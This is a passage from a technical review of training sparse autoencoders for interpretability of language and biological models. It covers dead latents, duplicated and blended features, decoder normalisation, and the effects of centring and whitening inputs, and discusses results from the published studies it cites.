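They attribute the remaining deaths to stale momentum. Each Adam step is the learning rate times a running average of the gradient, divided by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If a latent doesn't fire for a long time, both averages fall towards zero. When it fires again, the settings used here give the new gradient a weight of 0.1 in its average and the squared gradient a weight of 0.001. The step is then 0.1/√0.001, or about three, times the learning rate, which may be large enough to make the latent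 inactive again. They replace Adam with SparseAdam, which updates the averages and the weights only when the latent fires.

In a blind rating of 50 latents from each SAE, 31 from the SAE with the new initialisation scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, compared with 30 from the SAE without it. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, but the additional live latents do not appear meaningless. According to the training details, the encoder started as the transpose of the decoder, apparently in the baseline SAEs as well. If so, about half of the baseline's latents died despite tied initialisation.

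### Many latents on one curved feature

Duplication can happen even when every latent gets a gradient, because a feature need not be a single direction. Suppose a language model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, can rebuild every point, but rebuilding a point halfway between two of them takes both, and their activations add up to 1.41. With eight evenly spaced latents the worst total is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. An L1 penalty is proportional to this total, so each extra latent lowers the loss a little, although the language model still represents only one feature. In experiments on such a circle, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* found that the loss kept falling until dozens of latents covered the circle.

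These latents could otherwise have captured rarer features. To estimate the cost, the paper assumes that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that giving a feature n latents reduces its loss to n^−β. A small β means that the loss falls slowly, so additional tiles go on being useful for a long time. If β is smaller than α, the number of features captured by N latents grows only as

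N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents capture only five times as many features. In a simulation with a single curved feature among ordinary ones, an SAE with 100 million latents captured 3 million features.

Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on α and β, whose values are unknown. The paper estimates α at about 0.5 to 0.7, because latent frequencies in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, fall with slopes between −0.57 and −0.74. But the paper's formula gives the slope as −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative and the tiling harmless. If tiling is common, latent frequencies are also a poor guide to feature frequencies.

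A better reason to doubt that tiling is widespread is that features in language models probably vary in strength. When the experimenters let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis.

When latents tile a low-dimensional feature, neighbouring latents should have very similar decoder vectors. On a circle, a cosine of 0.97 between neighbours corresponds to about 26 latents. Some Gemma Scope SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97, a tiny share of their dictionaries. The researchers looked closely at one SAE, which had about 262,000 latents, and found that the nearest neighbour of every such latent was dead. The live ones often fired on single digits or letters. Perhaps the SAE had begun to tile a feature there and the sparsity penalty then made one latent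 in each pair go dead, but the researchers had no firm explanation.

Duplication is easier to find in multi-expert SAEs, which divide the dictionary among many small autoencoders and use a router to choose which ones process each input. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained such SAEs on GPT-2 and measured the share of latents whose cosine similarity to another latent was above 0.9. The share was high when the router chose one expert per input and much lower when it chose two or more. This makes sense because, if only one expert is active and a feature occurs in inputs that go to different experts, each of those experts needs its own copy. When several experts are active, they share the same TopK budget, so a second copy takes a place that another feature could have used.

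Xu and colleagues also exaggerate each encoder vector's difference from the average vector of its expert, which cut the share of near-duplicates by more than half at an L0 of 16. They claim in their abstract a total reduction of 99% compared with existing multi-expert SAEs. But this tends to lower the cosines between encoder vectors regardless of what the latents detect, so lower cosines alone don't show that the SAE captures more features.

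### Latents that blend correlated features

A single latent is enough to show why the narrow SAEs in *Feature Hedging* merge correlated features. Let g₁ and g₂ be perpendicular features of strength 1, and let the latent fire at 1 whenever g₁ is on and at 0 otherwise. With b_dec free to adjust, the decoder vector with the smallest squared error is the average activation when g₁ is on minus the average when it is off. This vector contains g₁ once, and it contains g₂ in the amount

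P(g₂ on | g₁ on) − P(g₂ on | g₁ off)

If g₂ accompanies g₁ half the time and never occurs alone, the best decoder vector is g₁ + 0.5g₂. On tokens with g₁, its average squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a decoder vector of pure g₁. If the two features tend to exclude each other, the coefficient of g₂ is negative. The latent remains pure only when the features are independent.

A second latent for g₂ would remove the incentive to mix, provided it can fire when needed. If L0 is too low, it often can't, so even an SAE with plenty of latents can mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) demonstrate this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five perpendicular features, an average of two of which are on at a time. One feature is correlated with each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five exactly. They then started an SAE at this correct solution with L0 set to 1.8, and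 training moved it away from the solution by adding a piece of the first feature to each of the other four latents. When they reversed the correlation, the pieces became negative, as the formula above predicts.

In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore mean rejecting the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is below its true value, so a better starting point cannot solve the problem.

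An L0 that was too high also caused mixing, but it left many latents correct, whereas an L0 that was too low damaged all of them. SAEs also recovered more easily from a high L0. Those that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the right features, while those that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones. However, lowering L0 during training can't simply be combined with active-subspace initialisation, which lost its benefit in tests of this schedule because the latents drifted out of the subspace early in training.

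The true L0 for a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder vectors as a warning sign. Decoder vectors overlap more when their latents contain pieces of the same features. In the toy data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can classify labelled concepts, also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

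The exact value is uncertain. On Gemma, the average cosine hardly changed over a wide range of L0. Different latents may also need different thresholds, so one setting can be too high for some and too low for others. The average cosine also detects duplicates poorly, because 32,768 latents form more than 500 million pairs, so a few thousand near-copies would barely change it.

### What normalisation and tying could change

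Neither normalisation nor tying gives a silent latent a gradient. With fully tied weights, one vector receives both the encoder and decoder gradients, but both are zero when the latent does not fire. These methods can, however, change which latents are silent. Centring the inputs removes the constant term that can hold a latent below its threshold from the start. Tied initialisation starts each latent with the same encoder and decoder direction, which makes it more likely to be useful when it fires. It doesn't prevent the kind of death in the three-step example, where every latent started tied.

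Whitening could help with low-dimensional inputs because it gives every direction the same variance, which raises the effective rank. But it also amplifies directions that may be mostly noise. Initialising the latents in the active subspace avoids this because it leaves the data unchanged.

Dividing each activation vector by its own length could make tiling worse, because it removes the variation in length that stopped tiling in the toy experiments. The effect may be small in practice, because a real activation contains many features whose relative strengths still vary. A unit-norm decoder has no direct effect on tiling, because it fixes the lengths of the decoder vectors but not their directions.

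Rescaling the inputs doesn't remove the incentive to mix either. In the single-latent example, whitening the data also transforms the best decoder vector, and undoing the whitening recovers g₁ + 0.5g₂. Whitening could only help indirectly, by changing when the latent fires. Tied weights do change the problem, because a latent whose decoder vector includes some of g₂ must then also respond to g₂, even on tokens where g₁ is off.

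## Why are decoder vectors held to unit length?

Researchers hold decoder vectors at unit length mainly because, with no limit on the decoder, training can make the L1 penalty arbitrarily small without making the code any sparser.

### The scale loophole

If we multiply a latent's decoder vector d by 10 and divide its encoder vector w and bias b by 10, the latent fires on the same tokens at a tenth of the strength, because ReLU(z/10) = ReLU(z)/10. Its decoder vector is ten times longer, so it adds the same vector to the output. In the plane example, the activation falls from 2 to 0.2 and the output is still 0.2 × (10, 0) = (2, 0). With λ = 0.2, the penalty drops from 0.4 to 0.04.

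A single rescaling of this kind is harmless, because it leaves the active latents and the reconstruction unchanged. But as the decoder vectors grow, the penalty loses most of its influence on which solution training reaches. In the earlier example, reconstructing g₁ takes a total activation of 4 with two latents 60 degrees to either side of it, but only 2 with a single latent. At λ = 0.2, the penalty is therefore 0.4 higher for the two-latent solution. With decoder vectors ten times as long, it is only 0.04 higher, the same difference that λ = 0.02 would give with unit-length vectors.

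Without the unit-length constraint, gradient descent lengthens the decoder vector from the start. When only g₁ is on, the L1 penalty holds the activation at 1.9, so the output is 0.1 too short. A longer decoder vector would close this gap without increasing the L1 penalty. If the decoder vector has length c, the remaining gap is λ/(2c), which is never zero, so the growth slows but doesn't stop.

The problem is older than SAEs for language models. Evtimova and LeCun (2021), in *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, observed it as a collapse in the L1 norm of the codes when they trained image autoencoders without restricting either the codes or the decoder. This is a different sense of "collapse", in which the activations shrink towards zero but the latents may still have distinct directions. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) shows that rescaling defeats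 any smooth penalty whose minimum is at zero, and that adding layers to the decoder generally doesn't help.

### Resetting the length after each step

The most direct cure is to fix the length of d at one. Bricken and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Compute the gradient G of the loss with respect to d.
2. Remove the part of G that is parallel to d, leaving G − (G·d)d.
3. Give the result to the Adam optimiser, which updates d.
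4. Divide d by its new length.

Step 4 alone would keep the length of d at one, and their first implementation had only that step. But without step 2, Adam's running averages of past gradients include a component that would lengthen d, and step 4 cancels that lengthening every time.

That push can even turn the vector the wrong way. Let d = (0.8, 0.6), and let the gradient be (−0.43, −0.26) on every step. This gradient is the sum of a part parallel to d, (−0.4, −0.3), and a part perpendicular to it, (−0.03, 0.04). Only the perpendicular part measures how the loss changes as d turns, and turning d to reduce the loss means increasing the first coordinate and decreasing the second. When the gradient is constant, Adam moves every coordinate by the learning rate η, whatever the size of that coordinate's gradient. Here it adds η to both coordinates, which turns d towards the diagonal and makes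 the second coordinate relatively larger. If we remove the parallel part first, Adam adds η to the first coordinate and subtracts η from the second, which turns d the right way.

Even then, the update (η, −η) is not quite perpendicular to d, because Adam rescales each coordinate separately. Step 4 is therefore still necessary, and Nanda's code lacked it.

Bricken and colleagues report that removing the part of the gradient parallel to each decoder vector gave a small but real reduction in loss, though they support their design choices with anecdotal evidence rather than rigorous ablations.

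The optimiser can also store a vector of any length if the decoder's formula divides it by that length, as in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026). The gradient on the stored vector is then perpendicular to it, so the optimiser needs no special treatment. A softer option is to penalise the squared decoder weights, which discourages long vectors. Combining this penalty with a unit-norm decoder is pointless because a weight penalty then affects only the encoder, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) notes.

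### Weighting the penalty by decoder length

The other standard cure leaves the lengths free and changes the penalty to

λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_m‖d_m‖)

Multiplying d₁ by 10 and dividing f₁ by 10 no longer changes the penalty, because the penalty now applies to the length of the vector each latent adds to the reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, prefer this version because it needs no coordination with the Adam optimiser.

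Anthropic introduced this change in its April 2024 recipe and believed it was the most important one there. After training, the researchers still rescale each latent's decoder vector d to unit length by dividing it by ‖d‖ and multiplying the latent's encoder vector and bias by ‖d‖. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged, makes each activation measure how much its latent contributes, and makes SAEs easier to compare. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that setting a latent to 1 may not be an equally strong intervention in two different SAEs, and differing decoder lengths are an obvious reason.

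The conversion also shows that the two methods have the same lowest achievable loss, because any SAE with free decoder lengths can be converted to a unit-norm SAE with the same reconstruction and the same penalty. If free lengths help, they must do so by changing the course of training. One possibility is that short vectors turn faster. Anthropic suggests a starting length of about 0.1. A perpendicular step of 0.01 turns a vector of that length by about 6 degrees, but a unit vector by only 0.6 degrees. This could help latents find useful directions before the penalty drives their activations to zero, though Anthropic did not test the penalty separately from its other changes.

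Anthropic's January 2025 recipe keeps the length factor in a different penalty, λ times the sum of tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖). Because tanh levels off at 1, this penalty roughly counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths. Without ‖dᵢ‖, training could still lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate. An activation of 2 would add almost exactly λ to the penalty, but dividing that activation by 100 would reduce its contribution to about 0.08λ.

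### A minimum variance for each latent

Evtimova and LeCun wanted decoders with more than one layer, where it isn't clear which lengths to fix. They therefore restricted the activations instead. For each latent, they compute the standard deviation s of its activation over a batch and add

β·max(0, T − s)²

to the loss. In the plane example, a latent that fires at 2 on a third of tokens has a standard deviation of 0.94. With T = 0.5 it pays nothing. If we shrink its activations tenfold, its standard deviation is 0.09 and it pays 0.16β. The idea goes back to early sparse coding, where Olshausen and Field adjusted the length of each decoder vector until its latent had a chosen variance.

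With the variance term, an input's code depends on the other inputs in the batch. Evtimova and LeCun compute the codes with an iterative algorithm during training and train an encoder to reproduce them, so the encoder can later process each input separately. They compared the method with a unit-norm decoder on handwritten digits and small image patches. With a one-layer decoder, both methods learned similar features, such as pen strokes and edge detectors, and gave similar reconstructions. The variance term scored slightly higher on clean digits but worse on noisy ones. At the highest noise level, its reconstructions scored 12.2 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, compared with 15.7 for unit norm. It did better with a two-layer decoder, giving the best reconstructions at high sparsity.

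A variance floor also penalises dead latents, which the unit-length constraint doesn't. But it suits language models poorly because many of their features are rare. A latent that fires on 1 token in 100,000 would be inactive in 399 out of 400 batches of the size used here (250 inputs), so it would look dead in those batches although it may be working correctly.

### Removing the decoder

Oursland goes further in *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*. He argues that the decoder's real function was to prevent dead and redundant latents, and that explicit terms in the loss can do this without any reconstruction. His model has only an encoder. Each of its K latents computes a distance uⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where zero means a good match, and the loss is

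−log(e^(−u₁) + … + e^(−u_K)) − (log Var u₁ + … + log Var u_K) + ‖Corr(u) − I‖²

The first term is low when at least one latent matches the input. The variance term penalises latents whose output hardly changes. In the last term, Corr(u) is the matrix of correlations between latents and I is the identity matrix, so the term is zero when no two latents are correlated.

Oursland trained versions of this model with 64 latents on images of handwritten digits:

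| Terms in the loss | Dead latents | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Matching only | 64 | – |
| Matching and variance | 0 | 1,875 |
| Matching, variance and decorrelation | 0 | 29 |
| Variance and decorrelation only | 0 | 28 |

Redundancy is the value of the decorrelation term, which is a sum over 4,032 ordered pairs of latents. A value of 1,875 corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.68 in magnitude, and 29 to about 0.08. So the variance term kept all latents alive but left many of them strongly correlated, and the decorrelation term removed most of that correlation. Neither result needed the matching term.

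A linear classifier identified the digit from the full model's outputs 93.4% of the time, compared with 90.3% for an ordinary SAE. This comparison is weak because Oursland did not tune the SAE, and a classifier on the raw pixels gets about 92%. When he used the transposed encoder as a makeshift decoder, the reconstruction error was more than five times the SAE's.

The model is also probably not sparse in the usual sense. An output of zero means a match in this model, so about 47 of the 64 latents match an average image. Oursland counts the other 17 as active because their outputs are nonzero. The first term's gradients divide the credit for an image among the latents, and the average entropy of this division is 3.85, the same as for an even split among 47 latents.

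The variance term also has a scale loophole, in the opposite direction. Multiplying all encoder weights and biases by 10 multiplies every variance by 100 and lowers the loss by 64 × log 100, or about 295, without changing which outputs are zero or how they correlate. This may explain a result that Oursland leaves open. At the highest learning rate, Adam reached a loss of −1,420 and plain gradient descent only −967, yet the classifier did no better with Adam's features. A floor like Evtimova and LeCun's avoids this because variance above T no longer lowers the loss.

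Oursland's account of the decoder doesn't match how SAEs behave. A silent latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, whereas he says that a dead latent raises the reconstruction error and so gets a gradient that revives it. Two copies of a latent that each fire at half strength incur the same L1 penalty as one latent, so the penalty doesn't suppress duplicates, contrary to his claim. If anything, this strengthens the case for explicit terms, since the decoder is poor at reviving dead latents and suppressing duplicates. But the decoder also gives each latent a direction to write, and its reconstruction error measures how much of the activation the latents miss. Oursland didn't test his model on language-model activations, and it wasn't overcomplete, since it had 64 latents for 784 pixels.

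### What unit length leaves open

Fixing the lengths of two decoder vectors doesn't stop them from pointing in the same direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, so rescaling every vector to length one doesn't change their pairwise cosines. In the plane example, the second latent and its duplicate both have unit decoder vectors, as did the nearly identical latents in Anthropic's older SAEs.

The unit-length constraint also doesn't determine which directions an SAE learns. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) compared unit-length decoder vectors from 96 SAEs that differed only in their random initialisation. Some latents almost never reappeared in another run, but these unstable latents spanned much the same subspace in each run. The SAEs had divided that subspace into different directions, which they could do whatever the length of the vectors.

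Holding decoder vectors to unit length may somewhat reduce the number of dead latents. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) reports that, in a probabilistic relative of the SAE for images, the constraint stopped a few large decoder vectors from dominating the reconstruction and increased the number of active latents. But it doesn't prevent dead latents on its own, since Chaudhry and colleagues found many in Llama SAEs with unit-norm decoders. It also isn't necessary, since Anthropic's April 2024 recipe left few latents dead without it.

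The unit-length constraint preserves the penalty's shrinkage of activations, because it stops the autoencoder from weakening the penalty by lengthening its decoder vectors. In the plane example, a decoder vector of length 10 would have reduced the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01.

TopK without an L1 penalty doesn't have the loophole, because smaller activations don't lower its loss. Gao and colleagues therefore call decoder normalisation optional for TopK. They use it anyway because it slightly reduced reconstruction error in a test on GPT-2.

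One possible reason is that scale still affects which latents TopK selects. In the three-step example, TopK selected latent 1 for the first token because its dot product was 1.6 and latent 3's was 1.2. If we halved latent 1's encoder vector and doubled its decoder vector, it would write the same output when selected, but its dot product would fall to 0.8 and TopK would select latent 3 instead. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that latents with large encoder vectors can dominate the selection and deprive the others of gradient. However, in the SAEs it proposes, which compare only directions, unit-norm constraints made almost no difference once the output was restored to the input's length. With a unit-norm decoder, a latent's activation equals the length of the vector it writes, so TopK keeps the k largest contributions. An oversized encoder vector then makes the output too large, and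 training to reduce the reconstruction loss shrinks that encoder vector.

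## What does centring, scaling or whitening the inputs change?

With a unit-norm decoder, a latent's activation is a length in the units of the data, and those units differ from one SAE to the next. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report in *Gemma Scope* that activation vectors in Google's Gemma 2 models can differ in length by several orders of magnitude depending on where in the model they come from. Researchers therefore often transform activations before training an SAE on them. Centring, scaling by one number and whitening all use the same constants for every token, whereas dividing each vector by its own length uses a divisor that varies from token to token. Centring can subtract the mean, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations) or the learned pre-encoder bias b_dec.

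### Folding the constants into the weights

Suppose we train an SAE on x′ = (x − μ)/s, and that its encoder has no pre-encoder bias of its own. Writing x′ out in full gives

f = σ(W_enc(x − μ)/s + b_enc) = σ((W_enc/s)x + b_enc − W_enc μ/s)

x̂ = s(W_dec f + b_dec) + μ

An autoencoder trained on centred and scaled inputs, (x − μ)/s, can be rewritten to run on the raw activations x. An encoder with weights W_enc/s and bias b_enc − W_enc μ/s computes the same latents from x, and a decoder with weights sW_dec and bias s·b_dec + μ returns the reconstruction in the original units. For example, take a single latent with encoder weight 1 and bias −0.5, and let μ = 10 and s = 2. An input of 14 becomes 2 after centring and scaling, so the latent's activation is 1.5. The rewritten encoder has weight 0.5 and bias −5.5, which gives the same activation from the raw input, 0.5 × 14 − 5.5 = 1.5.

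If the decoder vectors had length one before folding, they have length s afterwards. Resetting them to length one requires multiplying the encoder by s, which returns its weights to W_enc. Undoing the scaling therefore changes only the biases. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, gives the same rule for its standard SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise fold the mean and standard deviation of their data into the weights after training. Folding also works for TopK, because multiplying all activations by the same positive number doesn't change which are largest.

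Centring and scaling the inputs does not expand the set of functions that an SAE can represent. If the results differ from those of training on raw data, the difference comes from the initialisation, the path that training took or the strength of the sparsity penalty.

### How one constant changes the penalty

Dividing the data by s divides the squared error by s² but the activations only by s. For an SAE with an L1 penalty and unit-norm decoder vectors, the loss on the scaled data is

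‖x′ − x̂′‖² + λ(f′₁ + … + f′_m) = [‖x − x̂‖² + λs(f₁ + … + f_m)] / s²

where x̂ and f are the output and activations after folding. Training with λ on the scaled data is thus the same problem as training with λs on the raw data.

The SAEs in Gemma Scope have a penalty of λ times the number of active latents. This penalty doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, so dividing the data by s is equivalent to multiplying λ by s². If activations in one layer are 100 times as long as in another, λ would have to be 10,000 times as large to have the same effect. Lieberum and colleagues avoid this by scaling the activations from each part of the model to a mean squared length of one, so they can reuse their settings more reliably. Anthropic instead scales its data to an average length of √n, where n is the number of dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, this would make activations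 48 times as long as Gemma Scope's scaling does, so the same λ would have a different effect.

TopK has no sparsity penalty, so scaling the inputs can't make one stronger or weaker, but it can still affect the optimiser. Gao and colleagues note that the learning rate of the pre-encoder bias should in theory grow in proportion to the length of the data vectors, but they found that a very wide range of rates worked about equally well in practice. They also centred their data, so the bias may not have needed to change much.

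### A constant offset that decides which latents fire

Centring can matter much more than scaling. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and k = 64 on activations from language, vision, protein and genomic models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3. The settings were the same for every model except for the learning rate, for which they tried several values and kept the run with the lowest reconstruction error.

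For every language model tested, at least one SAE had no dead latents. On many protein and vision models, even the best run left most latents dead. The type of model doesn't fully explain this difference, because in the protein model ESM3, more than 80% of latents died in early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones.

In the layers with many dead latents, a few dimensions had large values that barely changed from token to token. The paper measures the size of this offset relative to the variation around it:

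γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ is the mean activation and σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. GPT-2 has a γ below 1, and AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15.

Suppose activations have 384 dimensions, as in AlphaFold3. One dimension is always about 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that encoder vectors start as random unit vectors and all biases start at zero. The varying dimensions then add a term with a standard deviation of about 1 to each latent's dot product with the activation.

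1. A latent with a weight of −0.01 on the constant dimension receives −10 from it on every token. The other dimensions practically never add up to +10, so the latent never fires.
2. A latent with a weight of +0.01 receives +10, so it fires on every token.
3. A latent responds to the content of the input only if its weight on the constant dimension is within about 0.004 of zero.

A typical weight here is about 0.05 in magnitude, so only about 7% of latents fire on some inputs and not others. About 47% never fire and about 47% always fire. TopK makes this worse because it selects the latents with the largest weights on the constant dimension for nearly every token. With k = 64, about 99% of 8,192 latents never fire.

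For other offsets, Simon and colleagues derive the approximate dead share before training as

Φ(t − C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The constant C is about 4.26, because the largest of 100,000 normally distributed values is typically about that many standard deviations above the mean. For ReLU, t is 0, and for TopK with these settings it is 2.42. The number of dimensions cancels out. At γ = 15 the formula gives 39% for ReLU and 98% for TopK, and about 98% of the latents on AlphaFold3 were indeed dead at the start.

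Across 454 layers from different models, the rank correlation between γ and the initial dead share was 0.82 for latents that never had a positive dot product and 0.89 for those that TopK never selected. The dead share also rose with γ in every synthetic-data test that varied the offset directly. The formula overestimates how many latents are dead when activations have heavy tails, because a few extreme tokens can activate a latent despite the offset.

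### Why training doesn't remove the offset

The pre-encoder bias is a learned parameter, so training could in principle set it to μ and revive the latents. On synthetic data with γ = 20, latents that had lost the TopK competition revived within about 200,000 steps. They didn't need the bias for this, because the winning latents became less active, which freed places in the top k. Latents whose dot products were always negative revived much more slowly, and not at all when the researchers froze the bias.

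The bias learns slowly partly because the latents learn the offset first. A small change to an encoder weight has a large effect when the input is 1,000, whereas changing the bias by 0.01 shifts the centred input by only 0.01. Once the live latents reconstruct the offset, little error remains to push the bias towards μ. When the researchers froze the weights and trained only the bias, it reached about 99% of μ within 120,000 steps, compared with about 87% after a million steps of ordinary training.

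On real activations, the bias may have to move much further. The mean activation in AlphaFold3 has a length of about 80,000. If the optimiser is Adam, each entry of the bias moves by roughly the learning rate per step, so at the highest rate in the sweep (0.001), each entry can move about 100 in 100,000 steps. This fits the finding that the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the distance after 100,000 steps.

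One layer of ESM3 had about the same γ as AlphaFold3 but a mean activation vector 160 times shorter. The SAEs trained on each model both started with about 98% of their latents dead. After the same amount of training, 98% were still dead on AlphaFold3, but only 83% on ESM3. Dividing the data by a constant might therefore speed up recovery, but it wouldn't change γ, so just as many latents would be dead at the start.

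Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss doesn't solve the problem either. It applies ReLU before using dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, so a latent with a negative dot product still gets no gradient. The loss helps at moderate γ because it keeps other latents from dropping below zero while the TopK competition is changing. But at γ of 30 or more, most of the permanently inactive latents were inactive from the start.

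### What centring recovered

The remedy is to start b_dec at the centre of the data instead of at zero, which removes the constant term w·μ before the first training step. In ESM3's middle layer, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training and about 25% with the auxiliary loss, but almost none were dead with centring. On AlphaFold3, centring reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. It made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, which have small offsets.

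This may explain why Anthropic could drop the pre-encoder bias in 2024 and still have few dead latents, if its language model's activations also had a small offset. The folding algebra shows that the encoder biases can also do the centring. Simon and colleagues point out that Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, which sets those biases so that each latent starts with a chosen firing rate, implicitly compensates for the mean.

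The revived latents appear to capture real structure. In synthetic data with γ = 40, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its best-matching latent was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without. For ESM3, the researchers tested 187 known biological concepts and counted those that at least one latent detected well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.7):

| Latents | Concepts, uncentred | Concepts, centred |
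|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred SAE found more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. But it may have had more live latents, so this doesn't show that each latent was better. Only about 1,400 of 8,192 latents were alive in an uncentred SAE trained on the same layer with a different k.

The choice of centre matters on some models. On 15 of the 19 models in the study, the mean and the geometric median were nearly the same. On the other four, a small number of tokens had extremely long activation vectors, which pulled the mean away from the typical activation. In one dimension, where the geometric median is the ordinary median, 99 activations at 1 and one at 1,000 have a mean of about 11 but a median of 1. On three of the four models, subtracting the mean left more latents dead at the start than not centring at all:

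| Model | No centring | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B (vision) | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B (vision) | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT (language) | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large (language) | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

The geometric median adds almost no cost, since the researchers estimated it from 500 tokens.

Centring can't prevent latents from dying for other reasons. With a strong L1 penalty, about 80% of latents died during training on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, although centring had left none dead at the start. The results were also less convincing for JumpReLU, an activation function that sets a latent to zero below a learned threshold. On AlphaFold3 and the genomic model Evo1, centred JumpReLU SAEs avoided dead latents by giving up sparsity, with more than 640 latents active per input instead of the intended 64.

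Even with TopK, centring left 73% of latents on Evo1 dead at the start of training and about 58% dead at the end. Four of the 4,096 principal axes account for 99% of the variance in this model's activations. Latents aligned with those axes have by far the most variable dot products, so TopK selects them over the others on almost every input.

### Whitening and the errors that count

Whitening removes this advantage by giving every axis a variance of one. If the covariance matrix of the centred data is Σ = EDEᵀ, where the columns of E are the principal axes and D holds their variances, the whitened activation is

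z = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ(x − μ)

In tests by Simon and colleagues, whitening reduced the initial share of dead features to zero on every model, including Evo1. Rescaling each coordinate separately still left 49% dead on Evo1, because it doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening only when the variance is concentrated in the equivalent of less than about 2% of the dimensions. If a single direction is responsible, one can instead remove only that direction, as Delisle and Tan propose.

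Active-subspace initialisation worked poorly on Evo1. It reduced the share of dead latents only when all latents started on one line or in one plane, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

We can fold whitening into the weights too, since it is an invertible linear transformation. But unlike centring and scaling, it changes the relative importance of different errors. The squared error in whitened coordinates is

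(x − x̂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̂)

which divides the squared error along each principal axis by that axis's variance. Suppose the data has two axes, with variances of 100 and 1. An SAE that reconstructs the first axis perfectly and ignores the second has an FVE of 0.99 in the original coordinates but only 0.5 in whitened ones. Whitening thus gives the SAE a strong reason to represent the second axis, whatever that axis carries.

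Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with and without whitening. The SAEs had 16,384 or 65,536 latents. They scored them on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Their sparse probing test uses a single latent. Two other tests switch latents off: one measures whether this removes a misleading association, such as between gender and profession, and the other measures whether it disrupts one concept without affecting others.

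| Measure (higher is better) | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Predictive performance preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a misleading association | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Disrupting one concept only | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved sparse probing by about five percentage points for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. The other two interpretability scores rose clearly only for ReLU, and even the improved ReLU scores were below those of TopK without whitening. Sarawatula and Klindt report one of these ReLU gains as 372%, but the score started at almost zero.

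The TopK results are also easier to interpret because TopK fixes L0. The ReLU SAEs had the same λ with and without whitening, but changing the scale of the data changes how strongly a given λ enforces sparsity. Whitened and ordinary ReLU SAEs may therefore have had different L0 values, which the paper's summary tables don't include. With TopK, only the gain in sparse probing was statistically significant.

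For TopK, the unexplained variance rose by about a quarter, from 0.163 to 0.206, although Sarawatula and Klindt call the loss in reconstruction modest. The share of predictive performance lost roughly tripled, from 0.010 to 0.032.

Why sparse probing improved is less clear. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction may have got worse because whitening gives all directions equal importance, including noisy ones. Simon and colleagues also attribute the improvement in features to the reweighted loss. But as the paper describes it, the method transforms the SAE's output back to the original coordinates before computing the reconstruction loss, so errors count as usual.

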